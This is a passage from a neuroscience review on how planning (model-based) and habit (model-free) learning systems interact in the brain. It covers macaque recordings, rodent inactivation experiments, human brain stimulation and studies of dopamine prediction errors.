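The striatal signal correlates positively with the latest reward and negatively with earlier rewards. Miranda and colleagues point out that this pattern does not show that the signal is model-free, because model-based and model-free learning use the same prediction error when the outcome appears.

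A planner must also notice whether the transition was common or rare. All four regions signalled this, but the cingulate did so most strongly and continued until the outcome appeared. The researchers measured the signal's strength by how much it explained of the variation in firing that all other factors left unexplained. This averaged more than 0.3 per cent across cingulate neurons, a small figure partly because the average includes neurons that did not respond to the transition.

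Neurons also tended to respond to common transitions as they did to high rewards. The correlation between the two responses was 0.50 in the cingulate, 0.33 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 0.47 in the caudate and 0.51 in the putamen. A reviewer suspected that the task produced this similarity, because a monkey that chooses well usually finds better rewards after common transitions. Miranda and colleagues agreed that the task links the two, but the correlations remained significant in a test that accounted for the link. Even so, they probably reflect a change in expected reward more than a separate response to the transition.

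#### The combination a planner needs

A planner has to combine the last choice, transition and reward to choose well on the next trial. When there are two outcomes, we can score choice A as +1 and B as −1, a common transition as +1 and a rare one as −1, and a high reward as +1 and a low one as −1. The planner should favour A next if the product of the three is +1, and B if it is −1. For example, choosing A, reaching its rare screen and getting a high reward gives 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the planner should switch to B.

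Miranda and colleagues found that neurons in all four regions signaled this three-way combination around the time of the next first choice. The signal was significantly stronger in the cingulate than in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or the putamen. No combination of only two of these factors had a comparable effect. In the cingulate alone, the neurons most sensitive to reward and transition also carried the most information about which picture the monkey would choose.

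However, the choice and the transition together determine which second screen appears, so the product is the same as a record of whether that screen was good or bad. The second learner that Akam and colleagues simulated uses this kind of information to follow a fixed rule, without planning. Miranda and colleagues accept that their signals may reflect predictions about such a hidden state, which a model-free system could use as its input.

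#### Values of the first choice

Miranda and colleagues next estimated model-based and model-free values for both first-stage pictures on every trial and looked for neurons whose firing followed them.

| Region | Neurons with model-based value only | Neurons with both values |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 30% | 18% |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 19% | 4% |
| Caudate | 23% | 8% |
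| Putamen | 24% | 5% |
| Expected by chance | 10% | 1% |

The caudate and putamen had almost the same share of neurons that followed only model-based values. At their peak, model-based signals were stronger than model-free ones in both regions, although the difference was clearer in the caudate. These results do not support a simple split between a model-based caudate and a model-free putamen. The cingulate had by far the most neurons that followed both kinds of value, which led the researchers to suggest that it helps determine which strategy guides a choice.

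The caudate did stand out in another analysis. After a common transition, its average firing was more positively related to the value of the chosen picture than to that of the rejected one. After a rare transition, firing instead rose with the value of the rejected picture and fell with that of the chosen one. The difference lasted from 170 to 370 milliseconds after a rare transition, but only from 280 to 320 milliseconds after a common one. Since a rare transition takes the monkey to the screen where the rejected picture usually leads, Miranda and colleagues concluded that the caudate updates values using knowledge of the task's structure.

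A simpler explanation is also possible. If A usually leads to a pink screen, as in the human version, the model-based values of the two first choices are:

Q(A) = 0.7 V(pink) + 0.3 V(blue)

Q(B) = 0.3 V(pink) + 0.7 V(blue)

Solving for the value of the pink screen gives:

V(pink) = 1.75 Q(A) − 0.75 Q(B)

If a neuron's firing simply rises with the value of the screen in view, then after the monkey chooses A and reaches pink, the firing will appear to rise with the value of A and fall with the value of B. If the monkey instead chose B and reached pink by a rare transition, the relationship is the same, but B is now the chosen picture, so the values seem to have flipped. A model-free learner also stores values for the options on each screen. The analysis of the flip included the values of the two first choices but not the value of the screen, so it cannot rule out that the neurons were simply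 tracking the screen's value.

Miranda and colleagues had expected stronger model-free signals in the striatum. They suggest that the monkeys' long training may have shifted striatal neurons towards model-based values or taught the monkeys a more elaborate description of the task.

### Similar wiring, different computations

In 2012, Doll, Simon and Daw raised a puzzle about the usual division of the dorsal striatum. Its dorsomedial and dorsolateral parts have similar internal wiring and both receive dopamine, so if dopamine carries a reward prediction error that trains cached values, it should train them in both parts. Yet researchers usually give the dorsomedial part a role in planning, which works out values without this error. The macaque recordings make the puzzle harder, because the caudate and the putamen both carried a signal like a reward prediction error.

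*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* proposes that both parts follow the same learning rule but receive different inputs. In this account, the dorsolateral striatum learns a separate value for each situation, as in ordinary caching. The dorsomedial striatum receives a successor representation, which is a set of predictions about which situations will follow the current one. The value of a situation is then:

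V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × w(s′)

M(s, s′) is how often the animal expects to visit situation s′ after s, usually with later visits counting less, and w(s′) is the learned worth of s′. The reward prediction error adjusts w(s′).

For example, suppose a lever press always leads to food, so M is 1, and the food's learned worth, w(food), is also 1. The press is then worth 1. If the rat eats the food elsewhere and finds it is now unpleasant, w(food) falls, and the value of pressing falls with it before the rat presses again. A separate cached value for the press would not change. This matches the lesion results. A rat without the dorsomedial striatum has only the separate cached values and keeps pressing, while a rat without the dorsolateral striatum has the predictive values and stops.

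The proposal also fits the anatomy of the macaque brain. Miranda and colleagues recorded mainly from the front of the caudate, which receives more fibres from the anterior cingulate than other parts of the caudate. Unlike a full planner, a successor representation relies on stored predictions from past experience, so it can adjust at once to a change in the food's value but not always to a change in where actions lead. If the proposal is right, a rat can pass a devaluation test without searching through possible futures when it chooses.

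In *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, Bogacz proposes instead that dopamine neurons projecting to different parts of the striatum carry different signals, with each group carrying the errors of the system it projects to. Miranda and colleagues found similar signals in the caudate and putamen, but this does not rule out Bogacz's proposal, because they recorded the firing of striatal neurons and not the dopamine that reached them.

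Rusu and Pennartz (2020) conclude that the dorsal striatum largely fits the division between habits and goal-directed action, but warn against equating goal-directed with model-based behaviour. The lesion results support this division, while the recordings show model-based information in both the habit and the goal-directed regions. A region can carry information that the animal does not need from it, so the putamen's model-based signals may have had no effect on the monkeys' choices. Testing this would require changing each region's activity during the task, which Miranda and colleagues suggest doing with ultrasound applied through the skull.

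## Can one strategy stand in when the other is silenced?

After 20 rewarded presses, a lever that reliably brings food has a cached value and a model-based value of about 0.99 each. The rat presses the lever no matter which strategy is in control, so each strategy might back up the other.

Every rewarded press can teach both systems. The food raises the model-free system's cached value for pressing and the model-based system's estimate of the probability that pressing leads to food. If pressing keeps producing food and the rat stays hungry, both systems come to rank pressing above doing nothing. Their values need not match, because the choice depends only on which action ranks highest. The rat should then keep pressing if an injury removes one system, or if planning becomes too slow or effortful. But this works only if each system learns while the other is in control.

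In a back-up of this kind, a different structure produces the same result. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally called this degeneracy, to distinguish it from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. Degeneracy protects against more kinds of failure. Suppose a cellar has two electric pumps, each with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in a storm, and the power has a 5 per cent chance of failing. The chance of having no working pump is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 6 per cent. Replacing one of them with a diesel pump that breaks down equally often lowers the chance to 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 1.5 per cent, because a power cut no longer stops both.

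A planner and a model-free learner fail under different conditions. The planner struggles when the animal is short of time, and the model-free learner goes on favouring a lever after the food it delivers has become unpleasant. Two systems of the same kind would share the same weakness. Damage to anything the planner and the model-free learner share, such as their dopamine supply, could still impair both.

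### Silencing the habit after training

Lesions made before training can show that one system is able to learn without the other, but not what both systems learn in an intact animal. To find that out, researchers have to train an intact animal and silence one region just before the test.

Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of hippocampus or caudate-nucleus with lidocaine*, tested this with rats in a cross-shaped maze. In training, the rats started from the same arm and found food in the same side arm, so they could reach it by heading for a place or by repeating a turn. They had four training trials a day for 14 days. On days 8 and 16, the researchers started each rat from the opposite arm for one test trial. A rat that headed for the place went to the arm where it had found food, while a rat that repeated its turn went to the other side arm.

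Three minutes before each test, the rats received an injection of salt water or lidocaine into either the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, or the dorsolateral caudate, part of the dorsolateral striatum. Lidocaine is an anaesthetic that temporarily silences neurons.

| Injection before the test | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
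| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the dorsolateral caudate | Went to the place | Went to the place |

By day 16, untreated rats were repeating their turn, but rats with a silenced caudate still went to the right place, so the long training had not erased their knowledge of where the food was. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* uses the word "un-masked" for this. The result does not show that the hippocampus went on learning after the turn took control, because the food never moved and the rats could have relied on what they knew by day 8. There is better evidence that the caudate learned while the place strategy was in control, because the habit could never have taken over if it were learned only when already in control.

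Packard also describes a later experiment that changed when this takeover happened. After some of the early training sessions, rats received injections of glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons. Rats injected in the hippocampus still went to the place on day 16, while rats injected in the caudate were already repeating their turn on day 8. The takeover therefore depends on how well each system has learned, not just on the number of trials.

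Coutureau and Killcross (2003) found a similar result with lever pressing. An earlier lesion study from Cardiff, *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats* (2003), had left open whether infralimbic damage stops a habit from forming or only from taking control. Coutureau and Killcross therefore trained intact rats extensively and silenced the infralimbic cortex only for the devaluation test. Untreated rats kept pressing for the devalued food, but rats with the area silenced pressed less for it. These rats had kept their knowledge of what the lever produced and could use it once the infralimbic cortex was silenced.

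Later work supports a role for the infralimbic cortex but makes that role harder to define. *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex in rats* (2011) reports that silencing the area weakened a well-practised response that conflicted with the appropriate one. However, a dissertation, *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior’s Status*, describes rats whose performance of the same action was goal-directed in one setting and habitual in another. Silencing the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit. Silencing an area that simply produced habits should not have this effect, so the infralimbic cortex may instead help to switch between the two kinds of control.

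Manusky and colleagues tested the dorsolateral striatum in 39 of their head-fixed mice. They used a virus to give neurons there an artificial receptor that silences those neurons when a particular drug is present. Control mice received a virus without the receptor. All the mice received the drug 30 minutes before each test, so its side effects cannot explain a difference between the groups.

After seven days of training at the final schedule, control mice pressed the lever about as much for a drink they had just drunk their fill of as for one they still wanted (p = 0.26, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no real effect). Mice with a silenced dorsolateral striatum pressed less for the devalued drink (p = 0.015), as did mice with only two days of training. The lever delivered no drinks during this ten-minute test, so the silenced mice could not have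 relearned what it produced.

In the omission test, where each press delayed the next drink, the silenced mice also pressed less than the overtrained controls and earned more drinks. Lower activity alone could explain that result, but it would not make mice press less for one flavour than for the other, so the devaluation test is better evidence that goal-directed control had returned. The devaluation result is statistically weaker, though. The test of whether silencing had a larger effect after long training than after short training gave p = 0.048 for devaluation, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and p = 0.001 for omission.

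Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, suggest that goal-directed control returns when the habit is silenced because the animal then has time to evaluate the outcome. If habits are faster, an animal may otherwise complete a habitual action before it has finished this evaluation. The habit could therefore pre-empt goal-directed control without suppressing it.

### Silencing the planner

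Showing that a habit has replaced planning is harder. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may ignore devaluation because it is confused or forgetful, or because it fails to connect what it knows about an outcome with what it wants. Its behaviour would then look habitual even though a faulty goal-directed system was producing it.

Packard and McGaugh's maze avoids this problem because a rat following a habit should make a particular turn. On day 8, after 28 training trials, rats with a silenced hippocampus showed no preference for either arm. That was enough training to learn the place, but apparently not to make the turn a habit. By day 16 the habit was strong enough to guide them without the hippocampus. An intact brain can therefore have a back-up strategy that is still too poorly trained to help.

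The effect of silencing a region may also depend on when the animal needs it. In *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) used temporary inactivation to separate learning a goal-directed action from performing it later. As the title indicates, they concluded that the prelimbic cortex has only a transient role. If an animal no longer needs a region that helped it learn, silencing that region is a poor test of whether a habit could replace planning.

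Researchers can briefly disrupt a region of the human brain with magnetic pulses through the skull. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) tested 25 healthy adults on three days. Each person received pulses over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on one day, over the left on another, and over the top of the head, as a control, on the third. The pulses dampen the cortex for at least 20 minutes, so the researchers sped up the two-step task to fit 201 trials into that time.

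Compared with stimulation at the control site, stimulation on the right reduced the interaction between reward and transition, the sign of model-based control (p = 0.01), but stimulation on the left did not (p = 0.89). The difference between the two sides was not significant (p = 0.13), so the experiment does not show that the right side matters more. The effect on the left seemed to vary with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly. After left-sided stimulation, people with better working memory kept a balance more favourable to planning (correlation 0.53).

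Neither kind of stimulation significantly changed the effect of reward by itself, which is the sign of model-free control. People's choices became relatively more model-free because planning weakened, with no clear sign that the model-free system compensated by doing more. Earnings did not differ significantly between stimulation sites, but this is weak evidence that the model-free system was an adequate substitute, because planning earns hardly more than simpler strategies in this task. The stimulation also came before the main task, so people were learning the values of new pictures while the cortex was disrupted. Unlike the rat experiments, this experiment therefore cannot show what an intact brain had learned before one region was silenced.

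### Can both systems learn from the same reward?

The redundancy argument assumes that learning by one system does not prevent learning by the other. This depends on the errors that train them. Suppose both systems learn from a shared error:

shared error = r − (V₁ + V₂)

If the first system already predicts a reward of 1, V₁ is 1 and the shared error is 0. V₂ therefore stays at 0 however often the reward arrives, and silencing the first system leaves the animal with no prediction of the reward. If each system has its own error, r − V₁ for the first and r − V₂ for the second, the second system can learn the full value too.

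In blocking, learning about one predictor of a reward prevents learning about another. Gibson and Shettleworth (2005) tested whether this happens between place and response learning in a maze. Their well-trained rats learned both strongly, as the back-up idea requires. But in three blocking experiments, rats that had already learned a response learned less about the place. The rats in Packard and McGaugh's maze learned the place first, so their place memory may have been a better back-up than in an animal that began with a habit.

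In *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020) simulated two systems, each with its own errors. The hippocampal system uses a successor representation to value each place, while the striatal system learns cached values for turns relative to landmarks. Both learn on every trial, and the one with smaller recent errors has more influence on the choice.

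In a simulation by Geerts and colleagues, partly switching off one system reproduced Packard and McGaugh's main findings. The place strategy dominated at first because the simulated rats, like the real ones, had explored the maze before finding food there. The habit took over later as its errors shrank, but only because the researchers had also built in a preference for the system that needed less computation. The simulation shows that two separate learners could produce these results, but it doesn't show that rats have two such learners.

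Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that the two systems are separate enough to replace each other. They describe rats that learned to perform one action for one food and then a second action for another food, always in that order. The experimenters stopped rewarding either action until the rats gave up, then gave them the first food for free. The rats performed the second action, which had always come next, even if the first food had lost its value. If the food had reminded them of the action that earned it, they should have performed the first action instead.

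In a related experiment, the rats performed an action less vigorously after the food it earned was devalued, but a cue could still prompt them to choose it. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that a stimulus-response link selects an action, and that knowledge of the outcome then determines whether and how vigorously the animal carries it out. If they are right, ordinary actions use both systems, and silencing one removes a stage of a joint process. Yet Manusky and colleagues' mice still pressed for a drink they wanted when their dorsolateral striatum was silenced. Mice can therefore select a familiar action without normal activity there, although the remaining activity or another region may supply the link.

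### A planner with limited memory

A planner may also need help with only part of a task. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, simulate a planner that can remember only a few of the transitions in its environment. The environment is a branching tree with two actions at each branching point and rewards only at the ends. The value of each action comes from one of two sources:

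Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + V(s′)], if the planner remembers any transition for that action

Q(s, a) = the cached value, if it remembers none

In one simulation, the learner makes two choices in a row, and each action leads to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time. These choices form a tree with three branching points, two actions at each and two possible results of each action, which makes 12 transitions. The planner can remember four of them, and the model-free learner supplies the values elsewhere in the tree.

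Farrell and Toyoizumi compare two ways of using these four memories. One planner stores transitions that have led towards a reward, while the other stores the transitions nearest the start, regardless of reward. The reward stays at one end of the tree for 200 rounds, then moves to the opposite side for another 200. Perfect choices would win it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of rounds, and random choices in 25 per cent.

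The planner that stored the route to the reward did better while the reward stayed in place. After the reward moved, the other planner did better for about 25 rounds because it could already plan routes to both halves of the tree. The first planner had stored nothing about the other half and treated it as worthless. In a second simulation, the final step always led to the intended place. The two planners did equally well before the reward moved, since cached values were good enough for such a predictable step.

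Farrell and Toyoizumi propose that the cortex learns the general structure of an environment while regions beneath it learn what is currently rewarding. The two systems would then hold partly different knowledge. A model-free learner could replace the planner on a familiar route but would lack the planner's knowledge of the rest of the tree.

The simulation makes the model-free learner look more adaptable than a real habit. When the reward moves, Farrell and Toyoizumi reset every cached value to 0, so the learner doesn't have to overcome an old preference, whereas a rat with a habit does. Memory use is also the only drawback of planning in the simulation, so control of a mastered task never shifts from the planner to the model-free learner. But in animals, some skills require the motor cortex during learning and not afterwards. Farrell and Toyoizumi have so far tested their idea only on simulated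 choices.

### When the substitute works and when it fails

Rats with hippocampal damage can do better than intact rats if the relationship their habit depends on stays the same. Geerts and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats swam through cloudy water to find a hidden platform. A landmark always stood at the same distance and direction from the platform, and the experimenters moved the two together before each session of four trials.

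On the first trial of a session, rats with hippocampal damage found the platform faster than intact rats, which lingered where it had been in the previous session. The platform and its landmark had moved together, so the damaged rats could still use the landmark to find it. They were worse than intact rats at learning the new location and improved little over the session's four trials, but they improved almost normally from one session to the next.

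A habit is a poor substitute when what the animal wants changes. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, trained 24 rats to find chocolate pellets in one arm of a maze. They then tested each rat twice, starting it from the opposite side with no food in the maze. The rat had an hour to fill up on the pellets before one test and filled up on its ordinary food before the other.

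When the rats still wanted the pellets, 14 went to the place where they had found them and 10 repeated the turn they had learned. After they had eaten their fill of pellets, 6 went to the place and 18 repeated the turn. Kosaki and colleagues concluded that the place strategy, unlike the turn strategy, depends on the value of the food. The rats might instead have used their knowledge of the place to avoid food they no longer wanted, but Kosaki and colleagues thought this unlikely because the same rats had shown no strong preference for the place when they wanted the pellets.

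In their second experiment, rats with hippocampal damage mostly repeated the turn that had taken them to food they wanted during training, whether or not they had just filled up on that food. In the test, the turn took them to the arm that had been empty throughout training.

An intact animal can usually correct a habit once it experiences the consequences. Balleine and Dezfouli report that even after long training, animals soon stop pressing a lever if each press delivers food they have come to dislike. Animals with damage to the network for goal-directed control are more likely to keep pressing, even for food they refuse to eat.

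## What does the dopamine signal teach?

Whether a habit can back up planning depends partly on which errors train the two systems. Most research on these errors concerns dopamine.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the link between dopamine and the reward prediction error to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. In monkeys, 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded dopamine neurons fired a burst when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. These neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

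The error r + V(t+1) − V(t) behaves in the same way. Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and juice worth 1 follows. The error depends on how much value the animal has learned to give the light:

| Value of the light | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | Error if no juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before learning) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
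| 1 (after learning) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the standard account, this error trains cached values through dopamine. A burst of dopamine strengthens the connections from the cortex to the striatum that were active just beforehand, and a dip weakens them. The next time the animal is in the same situation, its striatum signals a higher or lower value.

To test whether dopamine causes learning, researchers use optogenetics. They give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off with light from an implanted fibre. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 blocking experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, in which stimulating dopamine neurons made rats learn about a new cue even though another cue already predicted the reward. This is the expected result if the stimulation acts as an artificial prediction error.

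Recent evidence also suggests how the brain computes the error. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated a group of neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in untrained mice. When the stimulation was steady, dopamine rose briefly at the start and dipped at the end. V(t+1) − V(t) behaves in roughly the same way when value jumps up, stays level and then drops. The circuit therefore seems able to turn a value into an error without having to learn how.

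Dudhabhate and Costa count the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. But the resemblance is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, and many other dopamine neurons behave differently. Theorists can explain some exceptions by assuming that different neurons carry errors for different kinds of reward. The reviewers think the reward prediction error account is hardest to reconcile with findings that dopamine contributes to learning without reward.

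### Learning which cue follows which

Researchers study such learning with sensory preconditioning, which has three stages:

1. A rat repeatedly hears a tone and then a click. Neither means anything to it, and it gets no food.
2. The click now comes without the tone, and food follows it.
3. The tone comes alone, without food. If the rat goes to the food port, it has connected the tone with food.

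Simple caching cannot produce this result. In the first stage there is no reward, so every reward prediction error is zero and both sounds keep a value of zero. In the second stage the click gains value, but the tone is absent, so its cached value cannot change. The rat has to combine two things it knows, that the tone leads to the click and that the click leads to food.

In 2017, researchers in Baltimore and Princeton tested whether dopamine helps rats learn the first of these links. They taught rats that cue A came before cue X, then presented A together with a new cue, C or D, again followed by X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about C or D. On trials with C, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began. On trials with D, they gave the same stimulation two to three minutes after X ended.

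The rats then learned that X led to sucrose pellets. In the final test, the 18 rats with the light-sensitive protein went to the food port more often during C than during D, while 19 control rats without it responded about equally to both. The researchers then devalued the pellets for five of the stimulated rats, and these rats responded less to C than five others that still wanted the pellets. C had therefore led the rats to expect a particular food.

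This stimulation lasted longer than a natural burst, so the result could not show that dopamine normally has this effect. In a second experiment, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons from just before the end of one neutral cue until two seconds into the next. This prevented the rats from learning the connection between the two cues.

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, found that rats would press a lever to turn on a cue that had come before food, but not to turn on a preconditioned cue. This makes it harder to defend the standard account by arguing that the first cue had acquired value of its own.

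*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) applied this check to cues followed by dopamine stimulation. The stimulated rats again went to the food port more during C than during D, but they did not press more to hear C.

Another of their experiments tested whether stimulation strengthens the link between the cues or adds value. Rats normally respond less in the final test after very many pairings of the neutral cues, perhaps because they come to treat "the click after the tone" as different from the click alone. Stimulation should bring on this decline sooner if it strengthens the link, but increase responding if it adds value. After 12 pairings, control rats showed the usual preference for the preconditioned cue, but stimulated rats did not.

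These results leave open the possibility that dopamine sometimes adds value. Rats in the first of these experiments also pressed a lever for the stimulation itself, and Sharpe and colleagues cite other work in which a cue became rewarding after many direct pairings with dopamine stimulation. What an animal learns from a dopamine burst may depend on how long the burst lasts and what else is happening at the time.

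Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, so an independent result from Sydney is useful. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) presented rats with two neutral cues paired together, and later followed one of the cues with a mild shock. Drugs that blocked either D1 or D2 dopamine receptors during the pairing weakened the rats' learning of the link between the cues.

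### An error signal for neutral cues

These experiments don't show whether dopamine signals errors in predicting neutral cues or only has to be present for learning. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) looked for the error directly. A fluorescent sensor recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum of 14 rats while cue A came before cue B and cue C before cue D.

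At first, all four cues produced similar peaks of dopamine. The peaks shrank with repetition, as they would if the cues were simply becoming familiar, but those for B and D shrank faster and further. A state prediction error would produce this difference, because the rat can learn to expect B after A, but nothing predicts when A will come. If a rat starts with no expectation of B after A and learns at a rate of 0.2, the error for B falls from 1 on the first pairing to about 0.09 on the twelfth.

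Two smaller experiments tested this explanation in the nucleus accumbens. In five rats, the researchers reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D returned at once, even though the rats had heard these cues as often as the others. In six more rats, the researchers swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. The responses to B and D grew again, but developed over a few seconds. The rats had therefore learned which second cue to expect, not just that one was coming.

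When food later followed B, dopamine at the original recording sites also showed a reward prediction error, though less clearly in the dorsomedial striatum. So errors about neutral cues and about reward can occur in the same place. But Gläscher and colleagues found no consistent relationship between state prediction errors and activity in the human ventral striatum. Both results could be right, because their scanner measured blood oxygen rather than dopamine, but nobody has yet shown how to reconcile them.

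In the final test, control rats went to the food port more during A, which had predicted the food-paired cue, than during C, yet their dopamine responses to A and C were about the same. This was unexpected, because *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, describes recordings in which dopamine neurons fired to a cue whose connection with reward the animal had to infer. Costa and colleagues did find that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, reduced the accumbens response to A. Their evidence that dopamine signals errors about neutral cues is stronger than their evidence that it signals inferred value.

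Using one signal for everything also poses a problem, because a reward prediction error is a single number and a model of the world needs a separate error for each thing that might happen next. If a rat expects a click and hears a buzz, it should expect the click less and the buzz more. One overall level of dopamine cannot carry both corrections. Different dopamine fibres might carry different errors, or other activity in the striatum might determine which connections a burst changes. The sensors measure the average over many fibres, so these recordings cannot show whether either is true.

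### Values that reflect the structure of a task

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, studied dopamine as 18 mice did a version of the two-step task. A mouse poked its nose into a left or right port, and then an upper or lower port lit up, where it might receive a reward. Each first choice led to its usual second port 80 per cent of the time. In some blocks of trials, the upper port gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the lower with probability 0.2. Other blocks reversed these probabilities, and in neutral blocks both were 0.5.

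Over more than 180,000 trials, the mice tended to repeat a first choice if a reward had followed a common transition and to switch if it had followed a rare one. After an unrewarded trial, the type of transition made little difference. The choices alone could not distinguish between two kinds of learner, because both could explain them once the researchers had adjusted each to learn more from rewards than from their absence. One was a planner that learned the value of each port separately. The other inferred which port was currently good and followed a fixed rule for the first choice, like one of the "sophisticated habits" that Akam, Costa and Dayan had simulated.

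The two learners do differ in what a reward at one port teaches them about the other. Suppose a mouse thinks either port is equally likely to be the good one and then gets a reward at the upper port. Leaving aside the neutral blocks, the probability that the upper port is good rises to 0.8. The value of each port is then:

V(upper) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

V(lower) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

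Both ports had a value of 0.5 before the reward, so the mouse now expects less from the lower port without having visited it. A planner that learns each value separately would leave the lower port's value at 0.5.

Dopamine followed the inferred values. If a mouse had just received a reward at one port and then reached the other, its dopamine response was lower when the second port lit up. This happened in the ventral tegmental area, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum. In the accumbens, a port with a higher value produced more dopamine when it lit up and less when the outcome followed, as a reward prediction error should. Dopamine also varied with movement to one side and with how often the mouse had recently received rewards.

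Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, found something similar in a simpler and faster task. Five mice chose between two ports, only one of which gave rewards at any given time. Models that tracked the probability that each port was the rewarding one matched accumbens dopamine better than models that did not.

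#### Changing dopamine at the outcome

If these dopamine errors drive choices from one trial to the next, an artificial dopamine burst at the outcome should act like a reward, making a mouse repeat its first choice after a common transition and switch after a rare one. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of seven new mice on a quarter of trials, either just after the first choice or at the outcome. Five control mice received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein.

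| Time of stimulation | Effect on the next first choice | Effect on starting the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first choice | More likely to repeat it (p = 0.008) | None detected |
| At the outcome | None detected | Started sooner (p = 0.006) |

Natural dopamine responses were largest at the outcome, yet stimulation then did not change the next choice. The data were about 21 times more likely if stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. The stimulation itself worked, since the same mice would poke a port to receive it in a separate test. Silencing the neurons at the outcome in another seven mice did not change their next choice either, although in a simpler task silencing did discourage the action immediately before it.

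Blanco-Pozo and colleagues built a simulation to explain how rewards could affect both dopamine and choices without dopamine linking the two. In it, one artificial neural network represents the cortex and another the basal ganglia. The cortical network learns to predict what the animal will observe next. To predict rewards well, it must track where recent rewards came from, so its ongoing activity comes to represent which port is currently good. The basal ganglia network receives this activity and uses reward prediction errors to learn values and actions.

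This learning happens gradually during training. Afterwards, a reward changes the next choice by changing the activity of the cortical network, without needing to change any connections. An artificial dopamine burst just after a left poke strengthens the tendency to poke left at the start of a trial. A burst after a poke into the upper port strengthens only the tendency to poke that port when it lights up, which doesn't affect the next choice between left and right. The simulated animals therefore responded to stimulation at each moment much as the mice did.

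The simulation's learning is model-free. Its basal ganglia learn which action leads to reward in each state of the cortical network. These states carry some information about the structure of the task, but the simulation does not plan, because it does not compare the likely results of going left and right before a choice.

The mice in the experiment were already highly trained, so it does not rule out that they may have needed dopamine to learn the task. The researchers tested only the next choice, and dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra may have been unaffected. They also did not silence the cortex, so the evidence for its proposed role comes from the simulation and from other groups' recordings.

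Dopamine might help to build a model without being needed each time the animal uses it. This could reconcile the simulation, whose cortex learns what follows what without dopamine, with sensory preconditioning, which seems to conflict with it. The rats in the preconditioning experiments were learning a new connection, while these mice were updating a belief about a task they already knew.

### Learning to repeat an action

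In the experiments so far, dopamine signaled errors in predicting rewards or other events. The habit system might instead learn from errors in predicting the animal's own actions. Bogacz proposed in 2020 that dopamine neurons serving the goal-directed system signal reward prediction errors, while those serving the habit system signal how far the chosen action differs from the habitual one. In this theory, the goal-directed system chooses most actions early in training, and the habit system learns to imitate it. As the habit system becomes more certain, it has more influence on what the animal does.

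Such a system can learn with a simple rule. Let H(s, a) be how strongly it predicts action a in situation s. After the animal takes that action:

action prediction error = 1 − H(s, a)

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × action prediction error

The predictions for the other actions shrink towards 0. The rule doesn't include reward, so H comes to reflect how often the animal has taken each action in that situation.

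Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for this error in the tail of the striatum. Their mice poked a central port, heard a cloud of mostly high or mostly low tones, and went left or right for a reward. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to rewards. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to the outcome.

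Several findings suggest that the tail's signal was an error and not just a record of movement:

- It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning.
- It was smaller when a mouse repeated the action it had last taken after the same sound.
- It grew when unfamiliar white noise replaced a familiar sound, although the mouse made the same movement.
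- It did not change when a reward was larger or smaller than usual.

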